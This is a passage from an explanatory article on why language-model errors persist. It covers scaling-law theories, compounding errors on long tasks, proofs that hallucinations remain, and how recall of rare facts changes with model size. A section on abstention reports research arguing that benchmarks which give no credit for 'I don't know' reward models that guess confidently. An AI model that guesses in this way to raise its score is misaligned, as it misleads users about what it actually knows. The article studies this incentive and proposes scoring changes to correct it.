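Now rank the items from most to least common, and suppose that their frequencies follow a power law, with θᵢ proportional to 1/i^(1+a). The factor (1 − θᵢ)^n is close to zero for items much more common than one in n, and close to one for items much rarer than that. So the learner has seen nearly all the items down to some rank r, where 1/r^(1+a) is about 1/n, and few of the items beyond it. Solving for r gives n^(1/(1+a)). The items beyond rank r have a combined probability roughly proportional to 1/r^a. Substituting for r, the share of cases not yet seen falls as

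n^(−a/(1+a))

With a = 1, the exponent is −1/2, so cutting errors tenfold takes 100 times as much data. If 10% of cases are still new after 1,000 examples, 1% will be new after 100,000 and 0.1% after 10 million. With a = 0.1, where rare items make up much more of the total, cutting errors tenfold takes 100 billion times as much data.

The result depends on an endless supply of ever rarer items. If there were only m items, all equally common, the error would fall exponentially, roughly as e^(−n/m). Hutter also tried the learner on the first 20,469 words of a book. More than half of the distinct words appeared only once, and a power law fit the learning curve reasonably well. With more data, however, the errors fell faster than the power law because the vocabulary was finite.

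This model involves no averaging, so gains can slow for reasons unrelated to the "mean" in the popular argument. The error also has no floor, because with enough data it falls below any chosen level. All the errors occur on rare inputs. Hutter's learner never fails on an item it has seen, so the model does not explain why a chatbot might occasionally get an easy sum wrong.

Hutter calls the model "totally unrealistic" as an account of deep learning, though he believes it captures a true reason for the curves. Its main limitation is that the learner can't generalise. A real model can handle many cases that are absent from its data, just as someone who understands addition doesn't need to see every sum.

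### Skills in place of memorised items

Michaud and colleagues allow for generalisation by replacing items with skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. If the frequencies of use follow the same power law, the loss of a model with the top n skills exceeds the floor by an amount proportional to n^(−a).

If every skill uses the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to N, and the reducible loss falls as N^(−a). If a model must meet a skill a fixed number of times to learn it, the loss falls with data as D^(−a/(1+a)), the same exponent as Hutter's. In an artificial test with 500 small puzzles that appeared at widely different frequencies, networks learned individual puzzles abruptly at different points, while the average loss fell smoothly.

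Real language matched the account less closely. Michaud and colleagues found some tokens that became predictable suddenly at a certain model size, but most improved over several sizes, perhaps because predicting them took several skills. The predicted link between the two exponents also fits the corrected Chinchilla law poorly. A parameter exponent of 0.348 implies a data exponent of 0.348/1.348, or about 0.26, but Besiroglu and colleagues estimated 0.37, with a standard error of 0.02. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) also objects that the account usually treats skills as independent, when some may build on others.

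The largest recent test, *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), supports the idea that models learn in steps. The researchers tracked individual tokens across more than 110 training runs, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed level, dropped over a short stretch of training and levelled off again. Many tokens had this drop early in training, and progressively fewer had it later. The distribution of drop times was enough to reproduce the rate at which the overall loss fell, whether the researchers varied training time, data or model size.

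They also used the timing to give more weight to text whose tokens models tend to learn in the next stretch of training, and the loss fell 11 percent faster. The slowdown therefore depends partly on the mix of training data, which developers can change. But the experiment doesn't establish that tokens are learned late because they are rare, since some may be complicated instead.

In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) explain the data exponent differently, proposing that more data lets a model use words further back in the text. They measured how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the visible context grows (an exponent γ) and how quickly the correlation between tokens fades with distance (an exponent β, unrelated to the β above). Their theory predicts that the reducible loss falls with data as D^(−γ/(2β)).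 Models trained from scratch on short stories and on Wikipedia articles closely matched this prediction, although both collections are tiny by commercial standards.

Cagnetta and colleagues also point to artificial experiments in which the loss followed a power law even though the data contained no power law. So although rare cases are enough to produce slowing gains, they may not be the only cause. A shortage of new text can add to the slowdown. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) extends Michaud and colleagues' account to training that reuses text. Repetition supplies no new examples of rare skills, so the benefit of a larger model depends on how much distinct text is available.

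### How small gains lengthen tasks

Small gains in accuracy can greatly lengthen the tasks that a model can finish. The arithmetic behind this first became prominent as an argument against language models. In a 2023 talk, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, showed a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". ("Autoregressive" means that the model writes each token based on those before it.) If every token has a probability e of introducing an error, and the model can never correct it, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is (1 − e)^n. Errors compound as they do over repeated attempts, but a long answer has far more chances to fail. With an error rate of one in a thousand, an answer of 10,000 tokens has about a 1 in 22,000 chance of being correct.

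Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned the calculation round. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the number of steps it can complete with an overall success rate of s is

H = ln(s)/ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 100 |

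Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 percent makes the feasible task ten times longer, though it adds only 0.9 percentage points to the score on a test of single steps. Scores on short questions can therefore level off while the length of feasible tasks keeps growing, and the evaluator METR has found that this length keeps growing for software work. But as the last column shows, at any high accuracy per step, a task that a model completes 99 percent of the time can be only about one sixty-ninth as long as one it completes half the time.

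The extra accuracy can still require a much larger model. If the error rate per step fell as slowly with model size as the size term in the loss, a model would need nearly 900 times as many parameters to complete tasks ten times as long. This is an assumption, since the two need not fall together. If the error rate stopped falling at 0.1 percent per step, no amount of scaling would let the model complete tasks longer than 693 steps at least half the time.

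### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models could keep up a task that needed no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a list that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the first group tested, had less than a 50 percent chance of still being error-free by the fifteenth turn. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per step, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall to about 50 percent. Larger models lasted longer, and the benefit of size showed no sign of diminishing, though Sinha and colleagues tested at most four sizes from any one family and chose not to fit a scaling law.

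Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with a history that contained a chosen share of errors. With an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, apparently because the conversation had grown long. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had largely overcome that problem. But the more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did at turn 100, and using a larger model did not help. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. A model that has learned to continue text in the most likely way may continue a pattern of mistakes in its history.

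Qwen3 models trained with rewards to reason in writing before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the reward training directed these models toward completing the task, or that reasoning anew at each turn made them less dependent on earlier answers. Either way, systems that write token by token need not have this source of error, which depends on how they are trained and used.

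Written reasoning also helped when models had to add a whole list in a single turn. Even DeepSeek-V3, with 670 billion parameters, could not reliably add more than six numbers without it. When models reasoned in writing, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers at 80 percent accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply about one error in 10,000 steps and Gemini's about one in 540. These models date from 2025, and adding a list of numbers is far simpler than most real work. Sinha and colleagues also examined records of failed attempts at more realistic agent tasks. They judged that 20 to 48 percent of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning, though they acknowledge that such judgments are subjective.

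### Constant risk, key words and self-correction

LeCun's formula assumes that the risk is the same at every step. Similarly, the philosopher Toby Ord's *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) assumes that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a skilled person. The agent's success rate therefore halves each time the task gets longer by a fixed amount, called the half-life. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete half of one-hour tasks and a quarter of two-hour tasks. It would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks of about 19 minutes, and 99 percent of the time on tasks of about 52 seconds. Ord found that this model fitted METR's results well, but left open whether it would hold for other kinds of task.

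A good fit to average results does not show that every task carries the same risk. When some tasks are much riskier than others, a single average risk underestimates success on long tasks, as with pooled success rates over repeated attempts. Self-conditioning has the opposite effect, making long tasks harder than a constant risk would predict.

Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues (2026), in *The Architecture of Errors*, build on a model from 2025 in which the risk is concentrated in a few key tokens, about 5 to 10 percent of the total. If k of the n tokens are key, the chance of a correct answer is

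(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

where e_key is the error rate on key tokens and e_non is the much lower rate on the rest.

Concentrating errors in a few key tokens makes long answers more reliable only if those tokens become sparser as answers get longer. Suppose all the errors fall on 5 percent of the tokens, at a rate of 2 percent each. The average over all tokens is still 0.1 percent, and a 10,000-token answer has almost the same tiny chance of being correct as it would if the errors were spread evenly. But if a 1,000-token answer has 50 key tokens and their number grows with the square root of length, a 10,000-token answer has about 158, and its chance of being correct is about 4 percent, roughly a thousand times higher. Arbuzov and colleagues accept that reliability remains difficult where the number of hard decisions grows with the length of the task.

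LeCun's other assumption, that a model never recovers from an error, matters even more. If a model catches and repairs nine of every ten mistakes before they do harm, an error rate of 1 percent per step becomes 0.1 percent, and the 50 percent horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. If it can also repair mistakes later, success need not fall towards zero. Suppose a model on course has a 1 percent chance of going wrong at each step, and a model off course has a 20 percent chance of recovering. The model will be on course about 95 percent of the time, however long the task is, because 0.20/(0.20 + 0.01) is about 0.95.

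Whether models can correct themselves this well depends on the task and on how they check their work. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the running total at every turn, Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text soon filled the space available for the conversation. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Deleting older turns worked better, since the task needed only the latest total. Researchers have since used voting at each step to complete a run of more than a million steps without an error. An agent can test code and undo a faulty change, but it may be unable to recover a payment it sent to the wrong person.

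## Proofs that some errors remain

Checking an answer helps only if the information needed to correct it is available. For some questions it isn't, and researchers have proved that certain kinds of model must then make errors.

### A lower limit for calibrated models

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech, contains the most influential proof. It links writing correct text to the easier task of recognising whether text is correct. A revised version with the same central result, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, appeared in Nature in 2026.

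They divide all plausible texts into valid ones, V, and errors, E, which contain at least one falsehood. They assume that the training data contain only valid texts. |V| and |E| are the numbers of texts in each group. A pretrained model assigns every text a probability, and its error rate, err, is the total probability it assigns to texts in E.

The recognition task is called "Is-It-Valid". Half of the test texts come from the training distribution, and the other half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do this task if one counts a text as "valid" when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and as an "error" otherwise. The share of test texts that this method mislabels is err_iiv. Kalai and colleagues prove that

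err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the absolute difference between the total probability that the model gives to texts above the 1/|E| threshold and the total frequency of those texts in the training distribution.

Suppose each text states the birthday of one of 1,000 people, all mentioned equally often. With 365 possible dates, there are 1,000 valid statements and 364,000 errors. The model has learned 800 of the birthdays and gives each of those statements its true probability, 1/1,000. For each of the other 200 people, it splits 1/1,000 evenly over the 365 dates, so each statement gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000.

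The method therefore mislabels the 200 true statements about these people. These statements make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.1. The 800 statements above the threshold have a total probability of 80 percent in both the model and the data, so δ is zero. The ratio |V|/|E| is about 0.003. The formula therefore gives an error rate of at least 19.7 percent. The actual rate is 19.9 percent, because the model's guesses about the 200 people are wrong 364 times out of 365.

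The model could avoid these errors by writing "I don't know" for the 200 people. It would then put 100 percent of its probability above the threshold, compared with 80 percent in the data. δ would be 0.2, so the formula would no longer rule out an error rate of zero. But the model would assign zero probability to 200 true statements, and its cross-entropy loss would be infinite if one of them appeared.

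Pretraining therefore works against this solution. Kalai and colleagues show that δ equals the slope of the loss when one scales all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together. If δ is not zero, some rescaling would lower the loss, so a sufficiently flexible model should end its training with a small δ. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, which fits this account.

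### Facts that appear once

Nobody knows how many birthdays are missing from real data. Kalai and colleagues estimate this with a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that have occurred exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. They conclude that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the pretraining data, a pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong.

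The number of facts that appear only once in the training data indicates how many others never appear there. The model may have memorized the facts that appear once, so those are not necessarily the ones it gets wrong. The estimate assumes that people ask about each birthday as often as the training data mention it.

For facts with no pattern, the full result holds with at least 99 percent probability:

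err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the share of the N training examples whose fact appears only once, and |E_c| is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). The third term allows for chance in the sample and can be large. With sr at 20 percent and δ at zero, the guaranteed minimum error rate is about 8 percent for a million examples and 18 percent for 100 million. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can come close to this minimum, so no proof could guarantee a much higher error rate for such facts.

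These errors come from missing information, not averaging. If a model was never given a person's birthday, it has no answers to average. Choosing the most probable date would be no more accurate than picking one at random, and taking a vote among many attempts wouldn't help either.

This limit disappears for facts that follow a pattern or recur often. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because every capital appears many times in the training data. But the limit doesn't account for all errors. Chatbots have often invented references to books and articles, even though real titles tend to be mentioned repeatedly. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database.

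Some models also can't represent the pattern they need. A trigram model, an older type that predicts each word from the previous two, cannot use a pronoun from earlier in the sentence to predict whether "her mind" or "his mind" follows "completely out of", so it must be wrong at least half the time on an equal mix of the two. A better model removes that error. Similarly, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled out the word and found one.

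Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested whether models produce more false statements when more of their training facts appear only once. They used simple models that predicted each item in a film record from the one before it, trained on 10,000 records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0 to 100 percent, the share of the models' output records that were false rose from about 0 to about 50 percent. Miscalibration rose too, which is why the error rate could stay well below the share of facts seen once. The experiment supports the predicted direction, but these models are far simpler than a chatbot.

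### Abstention and the reward for guessing

The limit applies to calibrated models that have only been pretrained, and post-training can teach a model to abstain. As an extreme case, Kalai and colleagues describe a program that would never hallucinate because it answers only from a database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, therefore rejects the claim that hallucinations are inevitable, but maintains that accuracy will never reach 100 percent because some questions have no available answer. A model that always abstains when it should is perfectly reliable only if "I don't know" doesn't count as a failure.

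Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A model with a 30 percent chance of being right scores 0.3 points on average if it guesses and none if it abstains, so guessing is always the better strategy. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

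Penalizing wrong answers can change model rankings substantially. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and abstained on the rest. By accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, but if each wrong answer loses a point, o4-mini scores −56 percent and GPT-5-mini scores −5 percent.

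Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question. If a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above t. For a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is three points, so a guess with a 75 percent chance of being right earns 0.75 − 0.25 × 3 = 0 points on average.

In February 2026 they tested a simple way to reduce errors on four leading models. Each model answered a question twice and abstained if it judged the answers inconsistent. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71 to 61 percent but raised the score from 43 to 52 percent when each mistake lost one point. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method. When the questions included the scoring rules, versions of the method improved all four models' scores at every penalty tested. Without it, all four scored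 below zero when a mistake lost three or nine points, which is worse than never answering.

A very short proof shows that guessing maximises accuracy. The idea that this explains why released chatbots still hallucinate is a hypothesis about how developers choose between models. The experiment makes this hypothesis plausible, but it didn't involve training similar models under different grading rules, so it doesn't show how many hallucinations the grading causes.

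Some errors may also remain because models have some of the information they need to abstain but don't make full use of it. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studied ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The models' internal calculations distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions much better than chance, yet the models still leaned towards answering 27 percent of the unanswerable ones on average. A small program trained on some of those internal signals chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models did.

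### Variety against correctness

A model can also avoid errors by repeating only what it has seen, but its output is then less varied. Kalai and colleagues cite two theoretical studies of this trade-off, one by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan and one by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues. The studies show that, for broad classes of languages, any model that goes beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones.

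This matters for the popular argument, which includes complaints about both sameness and unreliability, because a developer can sometimes make a model more reliable by narrowing what it writes. The theory doesn't imply that the narrower output is mediocre, since a model could repeat only excellent sentences.

Miao and Kearns reduced errors in roughly this way. They trained language models on invented biographies, repeating a small, randomly chosen part of the data more often than the rest. In one small model, repeating 5 percent of the examples ten times late in training cut hallucinations by about 40 percent. They think the model became more likely to produce facts it had learned well, but warn that it might also bring up the repeated facts too often. The results depended on the type of model. In two versions of GPT-2, the same late repetition increased hallucinations, while early repetition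 reduced them by 8 to 10 percent.

Unseen facts also include discoveries. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, consider statements that the training data make plausible but don't settle. If γ is the average chance that such a statement is true, weighted by how often the model produces it, then

expected discoveries / expected falsehoods = γ/(1 − γ)

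At γ = 0.5, the model produces one falsehood for every discovery. At 0.9, it produces nine discoveries for every falsehood, but the discoveries are likely to be less surprising.

The researchers then trained models to propose chemical formulas and changes to DNA sequences, varying the share of facts that appeared only once. A higher share consistently led to more discoveries, defined as exact matches with results published after the models' knowledge cutoff. Rare facts can therefore be useful for discovery, even though they also predict errors. The ratio also describes only what a model proposes, and a laboratory test can reject false proposals before anyone relies on them.

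### Arguments from computability

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reach a broader conclusion with a different argument. They consider any collection of models that a computer could list one by one, which covers all current language models. They number the models and all possible questions from zero, then define the correct answer to each question as something other than the answer given by the model with the same number. Every model is therefore wrong on at least one question.

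A small change makes every model wrong infinitely often. The correct answer to question n is now defined to differ from the answers that models 1 through n give to it. Model 5, for example, is then wrong on question 5 and every later question. More training doesn't help, because the list includes every model at every stage of its training.

The proof is valid, but it constructs the correct answers specifically to make the models wrong. It doesn't show that correct answers in medicine or law have this form. It also doesn't rely on imitation or averaging, and it applies equally to any other computer program that answers questions. Xu and colleagues allow exactly one correct output for each question, so "I don't know" normally counts as a hallucination.

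Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, treat such results as limits on what larger models can achieve. They add a less artificial example, the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this correctly for every program. A model that must reply "yes" or "no" will therefore be wrong about infinitely many programs. Their theorem doesn't cover a model that can abstain.

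*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the computability result but disputes its practical importance, because infinitely many errors can have a tiny total probability. Suppose people ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty questions correctly is wrong on infinitely many others, but it fails only about once in a million attempts.

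Their proof uses a program that memorises every question and answer in its training data and returns a blank for anything else. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many shorter ones. With enough data, the training set will almost certainly include nearly every question people are likely to ask, so the program's error rate can fall below any chosen level. The proof assumes that the training questions come from the same distribution as the questions in use, and that every training answer is acceptable.

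For questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, Suzuki and colleagues' formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They prove that a huge amount of data is unavoidable without further assumptions, though they don't believe that practical systems need so much. They argue that where hallucinations are a real problem, the cause must lie in the data or the algorithm, not in computability.

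This memorising program fails only on questions it has never seen, much like the learner in Hutter's account of slowing gains. Kalai and colleagues' limit for patternless facts also depends on the chance of encountering something new. In all three cases, more data lowers the error rate, though perhaps very slowly. But the proofs assume that the distribution of questions stays fixed. New people are born and new events happen, so a model that stops learning will be asked about facts that were not in its data.

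These results concern rare inputs, and none sets a minimum rate for rare errors on easy questions. Suzuki and colleagues study only models that always give the same answer to the same question, and they explicitly exclude random sampling.

### Unbounded domains and fixed deployments

Arbuzov and colleagues ask whether developers can fix errors one kind at a time. They first prove that no finite set of fixes is enough if a domain keeps producing new kinds of failure that need different remedies. The result follows almost directly from that assumption. It also concerns the worst case, so the remaining kinds of failure could be extremely rare.

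A fixed deployment may be easier to make reliable. Arbuzov and colleagues define one by its tasks, data formats, users, knowledge sources, standards for judging answers and other conditions over a set period. For example, reviewing contracts from one jurisdiction is one deployment, and adding other jurisdictions makes it a different one. They expect most errors in a fixed deployment to come from a small set of recurring failures, and they prove that, if so, a modest set of fixes could achieve a chosen error rate.

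The second proof rests on assumptions that the paper doesn't prove. One is that a few kinds of failure cause most of the errors. Another is that the number of kinds of failure a single output can run into grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of hard decisions in it. The paper also treats the catalogue as finite, which it calls a modelling assumption.

A separate claim, which they call an empirical postulate, concerns how quickly developers can discover the catalogue. It holds that the number of known kinds of failure grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of failures observed:

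kinds found ≤ A + σ ln T

T is the number of observed failures, and A and σ are constants for the deployment. The paper uses 1.85 as a cautious value for σ. If developers discover new kinds of failure as fast as this limit allows, they need about 15 times as many observed failures to find five more kinds, and about 220 times as many to find ten more. They would find the common problems quickly but could take a very long time to find the rare ones.

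The evidence for the postulate is limited. One survey sorted the errors of 83 models into 17 categories, and two types of error accounted for 86 percent of failures on HumanEval, a programming test. But researchers choose how finely to divide the categories. One of the two types, AssertionError, usually means only that a program's result failed a check, which could have many causes. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are an imperfect guide to the underlying failures. They also note that nobody has yet tested the postulate directly by counting how many new kinds of failure appear as failures accumulate within one fixed deployment.

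Proofs can show that an error rate is above zero when their assumptions hold, but not how high it is in a real system. Kalai and colleagues' figure of 20 percent is an illustration, not a count from real training data, and a minimum of 20 percent would be compatible with an actual rate of 90 percent. The proofs also can't show whether errors are becoming rarer, because an error rate that halves every year still stays above zero.

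## Rare facts and severe errors across model sizes

Whether errors become rarer as models grow has to be measured, and the answer depends on the kind of error. Larger models recall more rare facts, though the gains are slow. They also make fewer mistakes overall, but two studies from 2026 concluded that their mistakes multiply faster within an answer and that a larger share of them are severe.

### Facts that few documents mention

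In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how accuracy on a question depends on the number of relevant training documents. For the question "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, was the largest model whose training data they could search. It answered about 25 percent of trivia questions correctly with about ten relevant documents, and more than 55 percent with about 10,000.

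People who could consult the relevant text did best on the questions about rare facts, which suggests that those questions are not simply harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a smaller model twice, the second time without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that had many relevant documents in the first training run, which suggests that those documents had made the model more accurate. However, the counts of relevant documents are rough. Of the 300 documents the researchers read, only a third contained enough information to answer the question.

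Accuracy on rare facts improved slowly as models grew. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose by about the same amount each time the number of parameters grew tenfold. Extending that trend, Kandpal and colleagues estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people. Their introduction gives 10¹⁵ for "competitive" accuracy, a thousand times fewer, so the estimate is very loose. It also holds only if developers keep training models as they did in 2022, when a model typically saw each document about once.

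### How much a model can store

Repetition helps a model store facts more efficiently. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) cites experiments in which models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, but only 1 bit when each appeared 100 times. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) used a different method and estimated the capacity of GPT-style models at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

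Specifying a year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with a billion parameters could therefore hold about 220 million founding years if it stored nothing else. Real models also need parameters for names, grammar and reasoning. According to a 2024 estimate, memorising all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. Some open models (those whose parameters anyone can download) are now that large, but most rare facts come up far fewer than 100 times in their training.

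In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tested how recall grows with model size, using 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 open models, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, each tenfold increase in size raised the share of correct answers by about 16 percentage points. The gain was 30 points at the fourth level, but only 2 at the most obscure and about 7 at the easiest, where most models already did well. As models grow, the improvement therefore shifts to rarer facts. Part of this pattern is built into the test, because Li sorted the questions by which of six reference models could answer them.

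Newer training methods made little difference. Among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026, newer models scored no better than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error. On reasoning tests, by contrast, small new models often match much larger old ones. Li argues that a model can learn a more efficient way to reason but has to store each arbitrary fact separately.

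The best commercial models have still made progress. At the sixth level, GPT-5 answered 44 percent of the questions correctly and the later GPT-5.5 answered 67 percent. At the seventh, the leading models answered only about 22 to 28 percent correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. OpenAI does not publish the sizes of these models. Li estimates the sizes from the same curve, so these estimates cannot be used as evidence for it.

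Li's test gives no credit for refusals, like most of the tests Kalai and colleagues examined. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 62 percent overall, down from 74 percent for Opus 4.6, and Li attributes such declines mainly to more frequent refusals.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, combined size and rarity in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and an automated system checked the titles, authors, years and other details. The formula is

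quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The researchers estimated α, β and γ from 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and the formula explained 60 percent of the variation in quality.

In a simpler straight-line fit, a tenfold increase in parameters raised quality by about 0.22 in the Llama family, while having ten times as many works on a topic raised it by about 0.08. At those rates, a model about 2.3 times larger would make up for a topic being ten times rarer. This is far more encouraging than the forecast by Kandpal and colleagues, but the task was easier in one respect, because each model could list whichever references it remembered best. The S-shaped curve implies that errors keep shrinking towards zero as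 models grow, but Smith and colleagues chose that shape because it is convenient and fits the data, so it isn't evidence that errors have no floor.

### Facts that models store but fail to recall

A model can store a fact and still answer a question about it wrongly. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it. Two questions asked for the fact in its original direction, such as where the band Oasis played its first show, and two asked in reverse, such as which band played its first show at that club.

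In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not work out fell from 85 percent at 1 billion parameters to 23 percent at 27 billion. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95 to 98 percent, but they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent of the facts when they answered directly, and 11 to 12 percent when they could reason first. Those figures are higher than an ordinary error rate would be, because a model had to pass all four questions.

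Rarity affected recall much more than storage. The table compares Gemini 3 Pro's results on facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of the Wikipedia pages.

| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled directly, if stored | 63% | 85% |
| Recalled after reasoning, if stored | 83% | 96% |

Kalai and colleagues' lower limit on errors is based on facts seen only once in training, and it concerns information the model never acquired. In failures of recall, the model has the information, but the question doesn't elicit it. Averaging explains neither kind of error, and developers may be able to fix failures of recall without more data or a larger model.

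The two tests cover different degrees of rarity, which could explain why these results seem to conflict with Li's. Many of Li's hardest questions are about computer scientists who have been cited only a few dozen times, and their work is less prominent than even a rarely visited Wikipedia page. Reasoning helped most at Li's middle levels and not at all at the most obscure one, as one would expect if the models had never stored those facts. The Wikipedia results also suggest that the 2022 forecast was too pessimistic for facts on Wikipedia, although Kandpal and colleagues measured rarity differently.

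### Errors later in an answer

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* in Nature in 2024. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) cites it for the finding that larger models become more capable yet give confident wrong answers. Both can happen if larger models decline fewer questions. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, a small model answers 30 correctly and 20 wrongly and declines 50, while a larger one answers 60 correctly and 35 wrongly and declines 5. The larger model gives twice as many correct answers, but also 15 more wrong ones.

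Chakrabarti instead claims that larger models' mistakes multiply faster within a single answer. The study covered 11 models from the open Qwen3, Llama 3 and OLMo 3 families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models wrote long answers to prompts from three collections: FActScore (biographies), LongFact++ (general knowledge) and WildHallucinations (people and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots). Claude then split each answer into separate claims and checked them against web sources.

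Chakrabarti estimated the rate of unsupported claims at the start and end of an answer, and defined degradation as the relative rise between them:

degradation = (end rate − start rate) / start rate

The end rate is therefore the start rate multiplied by (1 + degradation). The table applies this to the published figures for Qwen3.

| Parameters | FActScore: start | FActScore: degradation | FActScore: end | LongFact++: start | LongFact++: end | WildHallucinations: start | WildHallucinations: end |
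|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 97% | 2% | 99% | 63% | 72% | 89% | 92% |
| 1.7 billion | 90% | 6% | 95% | 38% | 57% | 66% | 88% |
| 4 billion | 67% | 39% | 92% | 27% | 49% | 59% | 82% |
| 8 billion | 42% | 63% | 69% | 21% | 42% | 50% | 87% |
| 14 billion | 16% | 127% | 36% | 19% | 34% | 54% | 70% |
| 32 billion | 14% | 230% | 45% | 11% | 28% | 45% | 85% |

On FActScore, the largest model ends its answers with an error rate of about 45 percent, versus about 99 percent for the smallest. Chakrabarti's alternative straight-line fit gives 43 and 93 percent. On the other two collections, the largest model also has a lower error rate than the smallest at both the start and the end. The claim that reliability gets worse with size rests on the degradation column, which rises from 2 to 230 percent on FActScore.

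Model size helps less at the end of an answer, though. On WildHallucinations, the largest model's error rate there is 85 percent, only slightly below the smallest model's 92 percent and above the 14-billion-parameter model's 70 percent. The largest model also has a higher error rate than the 14-billion-parameter model on FActScore, but that difference is within the margin of error.

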